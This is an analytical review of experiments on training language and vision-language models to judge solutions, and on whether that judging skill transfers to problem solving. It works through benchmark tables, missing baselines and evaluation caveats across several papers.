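The training problems come from DAPO-Math-17K, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems with known answers. At each step the model attempts 128 problems eight times each, and a program compares the 1,024 answers with the known ones and labels each right or wrong. The solving run uses these labels as the reward.

The verification run uses the labels for a second exercise, in which the model judges solutions. It first discards solutions that are malformed, too long or lack a single final answer, along with every problem that the model got wrong all eight times. It then picks 128 of the remaining solutions, spread over different problems and split evenly between right and wrong. The model judges each solution eight times and receives a reward each time its verdict matches the label. The answer of 42 to the cable problem is wrong, for example, so the model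 is rewarded only when its verdict is "incorrect". As training continues, the model judges solutions from its more recent attempts.

This makes about 2,048 outputs per step, against 1,024 in the solving run. The two runs also train on different problems. Problems the model always solves are still useful in the verification run, but they provide no training signal in the solving run. The verification run could also have used problems the model never solves, but the filter removes them because Chen and colleagues consider them too hard to be useful for training.

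The paper is unclear on how much of each solution the model sees when it judges. Its notation separates the reasoning from the final answer and gives the model only the answer, but the text sometimes calls this a solution. If the model sees only an answer such as "42", it can do little except solve the problem itself and compare results, so the reward favours reasoning that reaches the right answer. Training on verdicts would then include a lot of practice at solving problems, even though the reward checks only the verdict.

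### Solving scores after each kind of training

The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, with 16 attempts at each problem, and the average length of an output in tokens.

| Model | Trained to solve | Trained on verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 20.2% (1,604 tokens) | 21.7% (1,227 tokens) |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 28.5% (3,273 tokens) | 29.5% (1,936 tokens) |
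| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 38.9% (4,458 tokens) | 38.4% (1,152 tokens) |

Verdict training scored 1.5 points higher in the smallest model, 1.0 higher in the middle one, and 0.5 lower in the largest. The models trained on verdicts also wrote much less, with the 7B version using about a quarter as many tokens as its counterpart.

The averages obscure a difference between two groups of benchmarks. MATH-500, OlympiadBench and Minerva have hundreds of problems each, while AMC23 has 40 and AIME24 and AIME25 have 30 each.

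| Model | Larger benchmarks: solving | Larger benchmarks: verdicts | Competitions: solving | Competitions: verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28.9 | 30.3 | 11.4 | 13.0 |
| 3B | 34.7 | 38.3 | 22.4 | 20.7 |
| 7B | 44.7 | 46.6 | 33.2 | 30.3 |

Verdict training produced higher scores on the larger benchmarks at every model size, by 1.4 to 3.6 points. It produced lower scores on the competitions for the two larger models, though not on every test. The 7B model trained on verdicts scored 3.1 points higher on AIME24 and 6.4 points lower on AIME25, a difference of one or two problems on each test.

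Output length may explain some of this. The solving-trained 7B model averaged 7,053 tokens on AIME24, close to the 10,240-token cap Chen and colleagues set, so many attempts probably hit the cap before reaching an answer. A higher cap might have favoured the solving run.

### The missing untrained models

The table of solving scores omits the untrained models, so both kinds of training may have improved solving by similar amounts or barely changed it.

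The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives scores for all three untrained models on the full MATH set.

| Model | Untrained, on MATH | Trained to solve, on MATH-500 | Trained on verdicts, on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 55.2 | 53.7 | 54.6 |
| 3B | 65.9 | 59.6 | 65.6 |
| 7B | 75.5 | 70.9 | 74.7 |

At every size, the models trained on verdicts scored less than a point below the untrained model, and the models trained on solving scored 1.5 to 6.3 points below it.

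The comparison isn't exact, because the test sets overlap but differ, and the prompts and sampling settings may differ too. The difference in test sets probably makes the trained models look better than they should. In *VeriThinker*, a study of supervised verdict training, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested the untrained 7B model on MATH-500 itself. They used the same sampling temperature as Chen and colleagues and obtained 78.6%, which is 3.1 points above the figure for full MATH and 3.9 points above the model trained on verdicts.

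Prompts and answer checking are a bigger worry, since a stricter setup would lower every score in Chen and colleagues' experiments. Some evidence suggests that their setup was stricter. In a separate test of the 1.5B model, they took the most common of 32 answers to each problem, and this time they included the untrained version.

| Training of the 1.5B model | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | Minerva | AIME25 |
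|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.2 | 22.4 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Solving | 54.2 | 23.4 | 15.8 | 0.0 |
| Verdicts | 55.2 | 25.8 | 16.2 | 3.3 |

A majority vote usually does at least as well as a single attempt, yet the untrained model scored 52.2 here and 55.2 in Qwen's own test. The setup therefore seems to lower this model's score by about three points or more. Subtracting three points from the outside scores for the 7B model would put it between 72.5 and 75.6 before training. Its score of 74.7 after verdict training is within that range, while its 70.9 after solving training is below it. The same adjustment puts the untrained 3B model at 62.9, which would mean it gained 2.7 points from verdict training and lost 3.3 from solving training. These figures are rough, and a larger deduction would make the results of both runs look better.

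The majority votes are the only direct comparison with an untrained model's solving scores. Leaving out AIME25, where a single problem is worth 3.3 points, verdict training added 2.8 points on average and solving training added 1.5. The gain on MATH-500 is 15 problems out of 500, which could be chance on its own, but scores on the other two benchmarks also rose. Relative transfer from critique to solving, which is verdict training's average gain divided by solving training's, is about 1.8. This ratio reflects the solving run's small gain more than the strength of verdict training.

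Training could have raised single-attempt scores more than voting scores. After either kind of training, voting raised the 1.5B model's MATH-500 score by only about half a point over a single attempt, so its attempts at each problem must mostly have agreed. An untrained model's attempts usually vary more, so voting can correct more errors. If that was true here, training raised single-attempt scores by more than the table shows, but the extra gain came from making the model more consistent rather than enabling it to solve more problems.

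So the evidence still supports the claim that verdict training matches solving training, at least for these two runs. It also supports a real improvement in solving of two or three points for the 1.5B model. For the 3B and 7B models, it is consistent with a small gain, no change or a small loss.

Missing or understated baselines are common in this field. In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models. Most reported scores for untrained models that were well below the official ones, and in several cases the trained model did worse than a properly tested untrained one. Chandak and colleagues accept that it is not entirely fair to compare a trained model prompted without worked examples to an untrained model prompted with them. But they argue that training said to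 improve reasoning should at least beat a change of prompt, which requires no training.

### Shorter than what?

Chen and colleagues attribute the shorter outputs to better self-verification. They say the model learns to recognise when its reasoning has probably gone wrong, checks it then, and skips unnecessary checks.

On MATH-500, Chen, Ma and colleagues found that the untrained 7B model used 635 tokens per problem, compared with 783 after verdict training and 2,437 after solving training. Unless the two setups count tokens very differently, verdict training did not shorten the model's solutions. It changed their length much less than solving training did, as one would expect from a reward that never applies to a solution. This fits the accuracy results, which also stayed close to the untrained model's.

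The extra length may have helped on hard problems. *Reasoning or Memorization* (2025) warns that results for Qwen2.5 models on older benchmarks such as MATH-500 may be unreliable, because the training data may have included the test problems. AIME25 is the only benchmark here without this problem, since the competition took place after the models' release. On AIME25, the two larger solving-trained models scored 8.1% at 3B and 18.1% at 7B, compared with 6.3% and 11.7% for the verdict-trained models. The 7B lead is larger than on any other benchmark, but thirty problems are too few to draw a firm conclusion. *Reasoning or Memorization* also provides a generator of new arithmetic problems that could be used to check this result. Only accurate rewards produced steady improvement on those problems, and nobody appears to have tried a verdict reward on them.

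### Verification scores and the 7B exception

For the other direction of transfer, Chen and colleagues do report untrained scores. All versions judged the same solutions, written by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

| Model | Untrained | Trained to solve | Trained on verdicts | Relative transfer, solving to critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.58 | 45.95 | 62.31 | 0.02 |
| 3B | 59.82 | 55.19 | 65.69 | −0.79 |
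| 7B | 64.46 | 68.84 | 69.50 | 0.87 |

Averaged over the three sizes, solving training changed verification accuracy by 0.04 points, while verdict training raised it by 9.2. The near-zero average combines a loss of 4.6 points in one model with a gain of 4.4 in the 7B model, which became almost as good a verifier as it did with verdict training. The paper's summary, that models trained to solve gain only marginally and sometimes get worse, fits only the two smaller models.

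The failure to transfer in the smaller models may be weak evidence about solving and critique in general, because training can only carry over if the model learned something from it. The solving run barely improved the 1.5B model, judging by the majority votes, and may have made the 3B model a worse solver, judging by the MATH scores. If the 3B model got worse at both solving and verifying, that doesn't show that the two skills are separate. A fair test of transfer from solving to critique needs a solving run that clearly raises solving scores. Of the three runs, the 7B run may be the closest to this, given its strong results on AMC23 and AIME25.

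Another possible reason is what the verifier sees. In *To Mix or To Merge* (2026), models that scored higher at solving after reinforcement learning tended to be better at judging their own work from the final answer alone (a correlation of 0.63), but worse at judging it from the full reasoning (−0.53). Judging a bare answer is closer to solving, so if the solutions in Chen and colleagues' test gave little besides an answer, a stronger solver would have had an advantage that it might lose on a test of finding errors in reasoning.

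Accuracy on this test is also hard to interpret because the paper does not give the share of correct solutions. Chen, Ma and colleagues report that the model that wrote the solutions solves 94% of MATH-500 and 39% of AIME25, so a large majority of the solutions could be correct. Random verdicts would score 50% whatever the share. The untrained 1.5B model scored below 50%, which suggests that it leaned towards whichever verdict was less often correct, or often gave no usable verdict. Some of its 16.7-point gain may therefore come from learning to give verdicts in the required format, or to accept more solutions, rather than from finding errors. Separate accuracy figures for correct and incorrect solutions would show how much.

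The majority-vote results are some evidence that the skill is real. Chen and colleagues combined the majority vote over the 1.5B model's 32 answers with the model's own verdicts on them. For the version trained on verdicts, this added 1.2 points on MATH-500, 1.4 on OlympiadBench and one problem on AIME25, with no change on Minerva. For the untrained version, it made almost no difference on most tests and lowered the Minerva score by 3.6 points. The solving-trained version lost 1.2 points on MATH-500 and 2.2 on Minerva. The gains from verdict training are small, but the model trained by critique fine-tuning gained nothing from using its own verdicts.

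### Continuing from a flawed start

If verdict training helps a model notice mistakes, the benefit should be easiest to see when the model has to continue a flawed solution. Chen and colleagues collected 1,545 problems from several benchmarks and had the untrained 7B model solve them. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then rewrote the openings of these solutions as a varying number of steps and inserted errors. Each model under test received a problem with its flawed opening and succeeded if it continued to a correct final answer.

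The version trained on verdicts succeeded clearly more often than the untrained and solving-trained versions, which had similar success rates. The paper shows these rates only in a chart. This comparison is the most direct support for the idea that verdict training changes how a model solves problems, and unlike the main results, it includes an untrained model.

This result does not establish that the model found the errors, since it could also succeed by ignoring the opening and starting again. The same test with sound openings would have helped distinguish these explanations, because a model that detects errors should gain most when the opening is flawed, whereas a model that starts again should do about equally well with both. Verdict training also gives a model long practice at reading wrong answers, which solving training never does. Some of the advantage could come from this familiarity,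 and that part would disappear in ordinary solving, where no one supplies a flawed opening.

### Combining the two rewards

Chen and colleagues also tried two schedules that use both rewards. Verify-Init trains on verdicts for 400 steps and then on solving for 600. Verify-Alter adds a period of verdict training after every few steps of solving, in which the model judges the solutions from those steps. They compared both with Mixed-Train, an earlier method that rewards solving and verification within the same step. Each method ran for 1,000 steps in total, and the figures are again averages over the six benchmarks.

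| Training | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving only | 20.2 | 28.5 | 38.9 |
| Verdicts only | 21.7 | 29.5 | 38.4 |
| Mixed-Train | 21.1 | 28.5 | 37.2 |
| Verify-Init | 21.6 | 29.1 | 38.7 |
| Verify-Alter | 22.7 | 29.4 | 40.3 |

Verify-Alter beat solving training by 2.5 points in the smallest model, 0.9 in the middle one and 1.4 in the largest. It beat verdict training alone by 1.0 points in the smallest model and 1.9 in the largest, but was 0.1 behind in the middle one. Much of its lead over solving training in the smallest model comes from the competitions. It scored 5.9 points higher on AMC23, a difference of two to three problems, and 3.4 points higher on AIME25, a difference of one problem. On the three larger benchmarks, it led by 1.3 points. At 7B, Verify-Alter did well on the competitions and kept the advantage of verdict training elsewhere, which is the best argument for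 combining verdict and solving training.

Verify-Init is more useful for diagnosing the solving reward than as a training method. Its scores are within half a point of verdict training alone at all three model sizes, so following 400 steps of verdict training with 600 steps of solving training added almost nothing beyond what another 600 steps of verdict training would have. This again suggests that the solving reward was weak in these experiments.

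The missing baseline also affects the combined schedules. All 15 trained models (five methods at three sizes) scored lower on MATH-500 than Qwen reports for the untrained model on MATH. The best method at a given size may only be the one that reduced accuracy least.

The largest model in these experiments has 7 billion parameters, and the advantage of verdict training over solving training shrank as model size increased. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested larger models or subjects other than mathematics.

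### Verdicts as targets for supervised learning

Chen, Ma and colleagues trained on verdicts without reinforcement learning and, unlike Chen and colleagues, reported every solving score from before training. They collected about 340,000 pairs of a problem and a worked solution, each labelled right or wrong. They trained the model to output one fixed sentence for every correct solution and another for every incorrect one, and computed the loss only on that sentence. The model writes no reasoning before its verdict, so it gets no practice at solving the problem again, and the targets contain no mathematics to copy. Their experiment is therefore a stricter test of verdict training than the reinforcement learning runs.

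The purpose was to shorten the outputs of models that reason at length and often recheck correct steps. The table gives average accuracy and output length on MATH-500, AIME24 and AIME25. The last column shows a control in which the models learned from short written solutions.

| Model | Before | Trained on verdicts | Trained on short solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 62.3% (10,407 tokens) | 64.0% (7,264) | 57.5% (6,864) |
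| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 71.2% (9,554 tokens) | 74.3% (6,327) | 64.8% (7,297) |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 55.1% (10,928 tokens) | 55.5% (8,265) | 46.2% (7,358) |

Verdict training cut solution length by 24 to 34% and raised accuracy by 0.4 to 3.1 points. Most of that gain comes from the two AIME tests, which have only 30 problems each, so the safest conclusion is that accuracy held steady. Training on short solutions reduced length by a similar amount but lowered accuracy by 4.8 to 8.9 points.

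R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's AIME 2024 score fell by more than ten points after fine-tuning on GPT-4o's critiques, but rose slightly after verdict training. Verdict targets are much shorter than any critique, so short targets alone can't explain the drop. The model may have learned to imitate the brief mathematical reasoning in GPT-4o's critiques, whereas the verdict target is a fixed sentence with no reasoning to imitate. Chen, Ma and colleagues also trained only a small set of added parameters, which limits how much training can change the model.

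A further experiment varied the labels for the 7B model. Swapping the two sentences, so that correct solutions got the negative one, shortened outputs about as much as the true labels did, with no loss of accuracy on MATH-500. Replacing the sentences with "Yes" and "No", or with "North" and "South", had the same effect. Random labels did not shorten outputs. The model must therefore have learned something from the difference between right and wrong solutions, regardless of which label was assigned to each. The random-label result also shows that training on short replies does not by itself make every reply short. This control makes the finding stronger evidence than most gains on Qwen models, because random rewards have substantially raised the scores of Qwen2.5-Math.

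Another test resembles the one with flawed openings but also includes sound ones. For 50 problems from MATH-500, Chen, Ma and colleagues took correct solutions by the 7B model and cut each off just before the first "Wait", the word that usually begins its checks. After verdict training, the model was much less likely than the original to write "Wait" at that point. When the researchers inserted an error, such as 3 × 7 = 27, the trained model was about 1% more likely than the original to write it. The model trained on short solutions was less likely to check in both cases. Verdict training thus made checks more selective, though the increase after an error was tiny. It mainly removed needless checks and kept the useful ones, which explains why it saved so many tokens and added little accuracy.

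Chen, Ma and colleagues applied the same training to three Qwen2.5 models that write short solutions, which contain few checks to remove. This provides a rough test of the reinforcement learning results.

| Model | MATH-500 before | MATH-500 after | GSM8K before | GSM8K after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 78.6 | 80.2 | 91.8 | 92.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 85.0 | 87.6 | 95.6 | 96.7 |
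| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 77.0 | 80.2 | 85.6 | 86.1 |

All six scores rose, by 1.6 to 3.2 points on MATH-500 and 0.5 to 1.1 on GSM8K. Chen and colleagues also trained the first model, using reinforcement learning. The MATH-500 gains are similar to the 3.0 points that their 1.5B model gained in the majority votes. Two quite different methods therefore produced gains of two or three points from verdicts alone, at least for small Qwen models.

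It is less clear how well these models learned to verify. The 7B reasoning model judged solutions to GSM8K by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct with 94.8% accuracy, but accepting every solution would have scored slightly higher, since about 95.6% of them are correct. On MATH-500, where about 85% are correct, its accuracy was 89.4%, and the reported precision and recall imply that it rejected roughly two-thirds of the wrong solutions. Precision is bound to be high when few solutions are wrong, so it is weak evidence that the models rarely accept wrong solutions, though Chen, Ma and colleagues interpret it that way. They also give no verification scores from before training, so their study measures the change in solving but not in verification, which is the opposite gap to that of Chen and colleagues.

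## Training a vision-language model to choose the better answer

A vision-language model takes both images and text as input. Much of the data for training such models to judge answers consists of a question about an image, two answers, and a label for the better one. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLaVA-Critic-R1*, trained a vision-language model on about 40,000 of these comparisons and found that it also became better at answering questions itself. It scored about 2.7 points higher on average than the model before this training when both were given the same prompt, and most of that gain remained after controlling for output format.

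They also report that four models trained to solve problems had become worse judges. That finding is less certain because those models differ in much more than the training task, and a more closely matched 2026 experiment found almost no change in judging after training on problem solving.

### From preference labels to a reward

The comparisons come from *LLaVA-Critic* (2025), a collection of 113,000 judging examples on 46,000 images. Humans or GPT models labelled which answer in each pair was better, or marked the two as equally good. GPT wrote a long rationale for each label, comparing the answers on five criteria. Wang, Li and colleagues removed the rationales and criteria, so the model had to generate its own reasoning for each choice.

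Choosing between two answers often requires answering the question. *PhyCritic* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the question is the colour of a tissue box on a counter, and the two answers are green and white. Both are short, clear and relevant, so a model can tell which is better only by looking at the image. Before training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model used in both papers, chose white, but the box is green.

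For each comparison the model writes its reasoning and then its choice. The reward is

$$r = 0.9\, r_{\text{pref}} + 0.1\, r_{\text{format}}.$$

Here $r_{\text{pref}}$ is 1 if the choice matches the label and 0 otherwise, while $r_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the model puts its reasoning in thinking tags and its final answer in a box. Training uses GRPO. As with verdicts, the label contains no solution steps for the model to copy. The two answers may contain such steps, but they appear only in the input. At test time the model sees only an image and a question, and answers directly.

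### Where the 5.7% comes from

The abstract reports an average gain of 5.7% across 26 benchmarks. This is a relative increase. In the main table, the average rises 3.1 points, from 54.28 for the untrained model to 57.38 for the trained one. That average covers only 24 benchmarks. It leaves out two tests of operating a computer or a website, which some of the comparison models could not do.

Two of the 24 benchmarks, VL-RewardBench and MM-RLHF, measure judging. Training raised their average by 6.8 points, so the overall gain is a poor measure of transfer to solving. The average given for the untrained model is also slightly wrong, since its 24 scores average 54.04. The table below therefore gives separate averages for solving and judging, recalculated from the individual scores.

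The untrained model averages 54.28 when it answers at once, whereas the trained model reasons first. With the same thinking prompt, the untrained model averages 54.37. The two averages are close because the prompt raises image reasoning by 1.1 points and video reasoning by 3.0 but lowers perception by 1.2. Wang, Li and colleagues also ran GRPO on the same comparisons, rewarding only format.

| Version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MathVista | MMMU | Solving, 22 benchmarks | Judging, 2 benchmarks |
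|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, direct answer | 67.8 | 50.6 | 53.4 | 61.3 |
| Untrained, thinking prompt | 69.6 | 53.8 | 53.7 | 62.0 |
| Trained on format only | 70.2 | 54.7 | 54.0 | 62.6 |
| Trained on preferences and format | 74.0 | 55.2 | 56.4 | 68.1 |

MathVista tests mathematics with diagrams and charts, and MMMU tests college-level subjects. On MathVista, 3.8 of the 6.2 points gained remain after the format control. On MMMU, the prompt and the format training account for 4.1 of the 4.6 points gained, so learning to judge added only half a point.

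Preference training averaged 2.4 points higher than format training across the 22 solving benchmarks, scoring higher on 20 and the same on one. These are single runs, but such a consistent lead is unlikely to be chance. The lead was 3.7 points on video, 3.3 on perception, 1.9 on image reasoning and 1.5 on charts. If a developer picked the best prompt for the untrained model in each category, that model would average 54.1, and the gain from preference training would fall to 2.3 points.

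Solving and judging both improved during the first 200 steps of preference training. Solving peaked around step 350 and then began to decline, while judging fluctuated.

### Compared with models trained to solve

Wang, Li and colleagues compared their model with four others that started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and learned to solve problems:

- ThinkLite-VL learned by reinforcement learning on mathematics, natural images and charts. According to *SoTA with Less* (2025), which introduced it, training used 11,000 problems selected from 70,000 for their difficulty. Wang, Li and colleagues describe it as trained on the 70,000.
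- MM-Eureka learned by reinforcement learning on 15,616 school mathematics problems, as Meng, Du and colleagues (2025), in *MM-Eureka*, describe. Training skipped problems that the model always or never solved.
- VL-Rethinker learned from about 38,870 questions on a wide range of topics. Wang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *VL-Rethinker*, reused informative earlier attempts and prompted the model to reconsider some of its answers. They then added a supervised loss on the reconsidered attempts that ended correctly.
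- Vision-R1 began with supervised training on 200,000 examples whose reasoning came from DeepSeek-R1. Huang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-R1*, followed this with reinforcement learning on 10,000 mathematics problems.

The table gives averages calculated from the individual scores, all with the thinking prompt. The mathematics column covers MathVista, MathVision and MathVerse.

| Model | Solving, 22 benchmarks | Mathematics only | Judging |
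|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 53.7 | 47.0 | 62.0 |
| Trained on preferences | 56.4 | 51.4 | 68.1 |
| ThinkLite-VL | 56.7 | 53.4 | 57.2 |
| VL-Rethinker | 55.6 | 55.0 | 53.9 |
| Vision-R1 | 54.0 | 52.0 | 32.3 |
| MM-Eureka | 53.6 | 50.6 | 59.8 |

On the full set, the preference-trained model solved more problems than three of the four other models, but on mathematics it beat only MM-Eureka. The full set favours broad training data, because most of its benchmarks are closer to the preference data's varied questions about natural images than to school mathematics problems. MM-Eureka gained 3.5 points on mathematics but lost 15.6 on V*, a test of visual search.

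ThinkLite-VL is the best available comparison for relative transfer, because its data is also broad and its training used only reinforcement learning. Preference training improved problem-solving by 2.7 points and ThinkLite-VL's training improved it by 3.0, a ratio of about 0.9. The ratio is only a rough estimate because the two runs used different images, questions and amounts of data.

### Whether solving training harms judging

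The untrained model averages 61.3 on the two judging benchmarks with direct answers and 62.0 with the thinking prompt. All four models trained to solve problems score lower, and Wang, Li and colleagues conclude that training to solve significantly degrades judging. The drops range from about 2 points for MM-Eureka to almost 30 for Vision-R1, which suggests that much of the damage comes from something other than the solving task the models share.

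Vision-R1 scored 29.3 on VL-RewardBench and 35.3 on MM-RLHF, well below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. This may be partly because it failed to answer in the required format. Huang and colleagues trained the model to put its answer in answer tags, while the test prompt asks for a box. MM-Eureka learned the same tags and still scored 59.8, so the tags alone cannot explain Vision-R1's low scores, but its 200,000 supervised examples may have fixed the habit more firmly. All four models also scored zero on OSWorld, a computer-use test on which the untrained model scored 2.7%. An inability to follow unfamiliar output formats after training would explain both results.

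Even without formatting failures, a model can score below 50% if it shares the weaknesses of the models used to select the test pairs, since those weaknesses can lead it to prefer the wrong answer. *VL-RewardBench* (2024) used small models to select pairs that are hard to judge, and another small model, Phi-3.5-Vision, scored only 28.2% on it.

The smaller drops are also uncertain. MM-Eureka improved from 52.1 to 53.8 on VL-RewardBench but lost 5.9 points on MM-RLHF. Most of the MM-RLHF scores in the paper are multiples of 1/170, so that benchmark probably has about 170 pairs. ThinkLite-VL's 4.8-point loss there would then come from a net change of eight pairs.

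Scores fell most in models whose training included supervised targets. VL-Rethinker, which added a supervised loss, fell by 8 points even though its training encouraged it to check its own work. Xiong and colleagues report that Cosmos-Reason1 and RoboBrain2, both built on the same Qwen model with extensive supervised training, scored 44.8 and 42.4 on VL-RewardBench, compared with 53.2 for the Qwen model without that training. ThinkLite-VL and MM-Eureka used only reinforcement learning and lost 5 points or less. The models' data and formats also differed, so this pattern is only a reason to suspect that supervised training caused the larger drops.

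### A matched comparison on physical problems

Xiong and colleagues ran a controlled experiment, which the four models do not provide. One of them also co-wrote *LLaVA-Critic-R1*. They trained the same Qwen model on questions about robots and physical tasks, such as what someone cooking vegetables should do next after putting a tray in the oven. Their solving data has 800 questions with known answers. Their judging data has 3,258 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, so choosing the better answer always means choosing the correct one.

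Each trained version in the table received 380 steps of GRPO. PhyCritic-Bench measures judging on physical tasks, and CosmosReason1-Bench measures solving.

| Training | Solving (CosmosReason1-Bench) | Judging (PhyCritic-Bench) | Judging (VL-RewardBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.3 | 51.6 | 53.2 |
| Solving | 63.1 | 52.7 | 53.0 |
| Judging | 57.1 | 62.2 | 54.0 |
| Both, mixed together | 60.2 | 66.7 | 55.5 |
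| Solving, then judging with its own answer first | 63.9 | 68.0 | 57.3 |

Training on solving left judging almost unchanged on both benchmarks. Relative transfer from solving to judging is about 0.1 on physical tasks, where the 1.1-point gain amounts to two or three of the 225 pairs. Relative transfer from judging to solving is about 0.3, much lower than the 0.9 from the comparison with ThinkLite-VL, partly because direct training added so much here (8.8 points). The paper does not specify whether the judging run rewarded the model for its own answer to the question. If it did, some of the 2.8-point gain in solving came from direct training.

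The best version of the model trained on solving for 80 steps and then on judging for 300. In the judging stage, the model first answered the question itself, then compared the two given answers with its own. The reward gave a weight of 0.2 to the model's own answer, 0.7 to its choice between the two given answers and 0.1 to format. Xiong and colleagues present the high solving score as evidence that learning to judge helps solving, but the reward for the model's own answer trains solving directly.

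An ablation removes that complication by using ordinary judging, in which the model gives no answer of its own. The model scored 61.8 on solving after the first 80 steps. Another 300 steps of judging raised the score to 62.6, a gain of 0.8 points, while 300 steps of solving instead raised it to 63.1, a gain of 1.3. Both gains are small, but judging practice did not reduce the solving ability the model had just learned.

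Training a model to judge answers better does not always make it better at solving problems. UnifiedReward-Think, also built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, was trained on general preferences, including preferences between generated images. Xiong and colleagues found that it scored 73.8 on VL-RewardBench, 20.6 points above the base model, but its score for solving physical problems fell from 54.3 to 51.8. Its training data had little to do with robotics, and it hardly improved at judging physical tasks either.

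### Order and mixture of training

Wang, Li and colleagues also combined their preference data with the ThinkLite problems. The solving column again leaves out the judging benchmarks.

| Training | Solving | Judging |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 56.4 | 68.1 |
| Solving only | 56.7 | 57.2 |
| Both, mixed together | 55.5 | 64.9 |
| Preferences, then solving | 56.5 | 62.9 |
| Solving, then preferences | 57.5 | 64.9 |

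Training on solving data first and preference data second produced the best solver, as it did for Xiong and colleagues. This solver scored 0.8 points higher than the one trained on solving data alone, but no run tested whether the same amount of extra training on solving data would have done as well. Mixing the two kinds of data produced a worse solver than training on either kind alone.

The fourth row gives another estimate of how solving training affects judging. Solving training lowered the preference-trained model's judging score by 5.2 points while barely changing its solving score. The drop in judging is close to the difference between ThinkLite-VL and the untrained model. But the model still judged slightly better than before any training, so it may simply have lost part of a recently learned skill.

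### Supervised training on the rationales

Supervised training on GPT's rationales did not produce the same effect. With the same 40,000 pairs, it left the judging score at 62.0, the same as the untrained model scored with the thinking prompt, and lowered the solving average to 52.8. Training on all 113,000 examples raised the judging score to at most 62.5. Since supervised training barely improved judging, its failure to improve solving is weak evidence about transfer.

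Reinforcement learning after the supervised stage raised judging scores to between 64.5 and 67.5, but the overall averages, which include judging, were 55.4 to 56.1, still below the 57.4 from reinforcement learning alone. Differences in setup weaken the contrast with critique fine-tuning. The largest gains from that method came from base models and from critiques that checked one solution, whereas Qwen2.5-VL-7B was already instruction-tuned and the rationales compared two answers on general criteria.

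### Other starting models

The gains were smaller for MiMo-VL, a model that already reasons at length, than for Qwen2.5-VL. Wang, Li and colleagues applied the same preference training to two versions of MiMo-VL. Judging scores rose by 6.3 points in the version trained with supervised learning and by 7.8 in the version also trained with reinforcement learning, but solving scores rose by only 0.9 and 1.1 points. Both versions were much stronger solvers to begin with, averaging 62.7 and 64.3 on the 22 benchmarks.

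Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct improved from 47.2 to 48.4 on average across 20 benchmarks. More than half of that gain comes from MathVision, which rose by 7.3 points, and MMMU, which rose by 5.8. Llama had no format-only control run, and on Qwen2.5-VL-7B that control accounted for almost the whole gain on MMMU. The paper describes improvements in judging for both model families but gives no judging scores for Llama.

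### Selecting among 128 answers

All the solving scores so far come from one answer per question. Wang, Li and colleagues separately tested the trained model as a judge of its own answers. The model wrote 128 answers to each question and compared them in pairs, with winners advancing until one remained. This takes 127 comparisons per question in addition to writing the answers. The table shows average scores across MathVista, MathVerse, MathVision, MMMU and MMStar.

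| Method | Average |
|---|---|
| Untrained model, one answer with thinking prompt | 51.5 |
| Trained model, one answer | 54.9 |
| Trained model, most common of 128 answers | 58.3 |
| Trained model, untrained model selects from 128 | 59.4 |
| Trained model, trained model selects from 128 | 64.0 |

Training improved single-answer accuracy by 3.4 points, and selecting among several answers added another 9.1. Only the first gain is transfer from critique training to problem solving. Part of the second gain doesn't require training in judging, since a majority vote adds 3.4 points. The trained judge's 4.6-point lead over the untrained judge is the most direct evidence of better judging, because both chose from the same answers.

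The 13.8% improvement from selection reported in the abstract is again relative. It is the average of increases of 16.5% for this model and 11.1% for the version that learned to solve problems before learning to judge answers. That version gave better single answers, averaging 57.2, but was worse at judging answers. Selection raised its average to 63.5, slightly below that of the model trained only on preferences.

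Both judges still missed most of the available improvement. For the model trained only on preferences, at least one of the 128 answers was correct on 93.9% of questions. That figure overstates what a perfect judge could achieve by sound reasoning, because many questions are multiple choice and 128 varied attempts will often include a lucky guess.

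## Whether models trained to solve become better critics

Companies have trained released models to solve problems on a much larger scale than any controlled experiment described so far. The models that learned to reason at length judge other models' solutions far better than ordinary instruction-tuned models do, but they gain little from judging their own. Comparisons between released models cannot establish how much of this skill came from learning to solve problems.

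### Before and after post-training

Lu and colleagues tested 37 open models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, as both solvers and verifiers. The nine benchmarks cover areas including mathematics, Sudoku, science and common sense. Twelve of the models are base versions of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, which have had only pretraining. They also tested the post-trained version of each, which Alibaba trained further to follow instructions and reason, so comparing the two comes close to a before-and-after experiment.

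Each model judged its own solutions, those of other models in its family, and those of models in other families. For each case, Lu and colleagues calculated verifier gain, which is the verifier's precision minus the solver's accuracy.

Post-training improved solving by 8.2% on average in Qwen2.5 and by 35.4% in Qwen3. Verifier gain also rose when the models judged solutions from other model families, especially in Qwen3, but it fell when they judged their own. The post-trained models rejected fewer of their own correct solutions but accepted more of their incorrect ones. The paper shows the sizes of these changes only in a chart.

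A lower gain on a model's own solutions does not necessarily mean worse judgment. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct solutions and rejects 60% of wrong ones. If the solver is right 40% of the time, 60% of the accepted solutions are correct, a gain of 20 points over the solver's accuracy. If training raises that accuracy to 75%, the same verifier reaches 87%, a gain of only 12 points, because there are fewer mistakes to remove. Having fewer mistakes does not explain why the models accepted a larger share of their wrong solutions. But Zhou and colleagues found that stronger solvers make errors that are harder to detect, so each post-trained model also had a harder task when it judged its own work.

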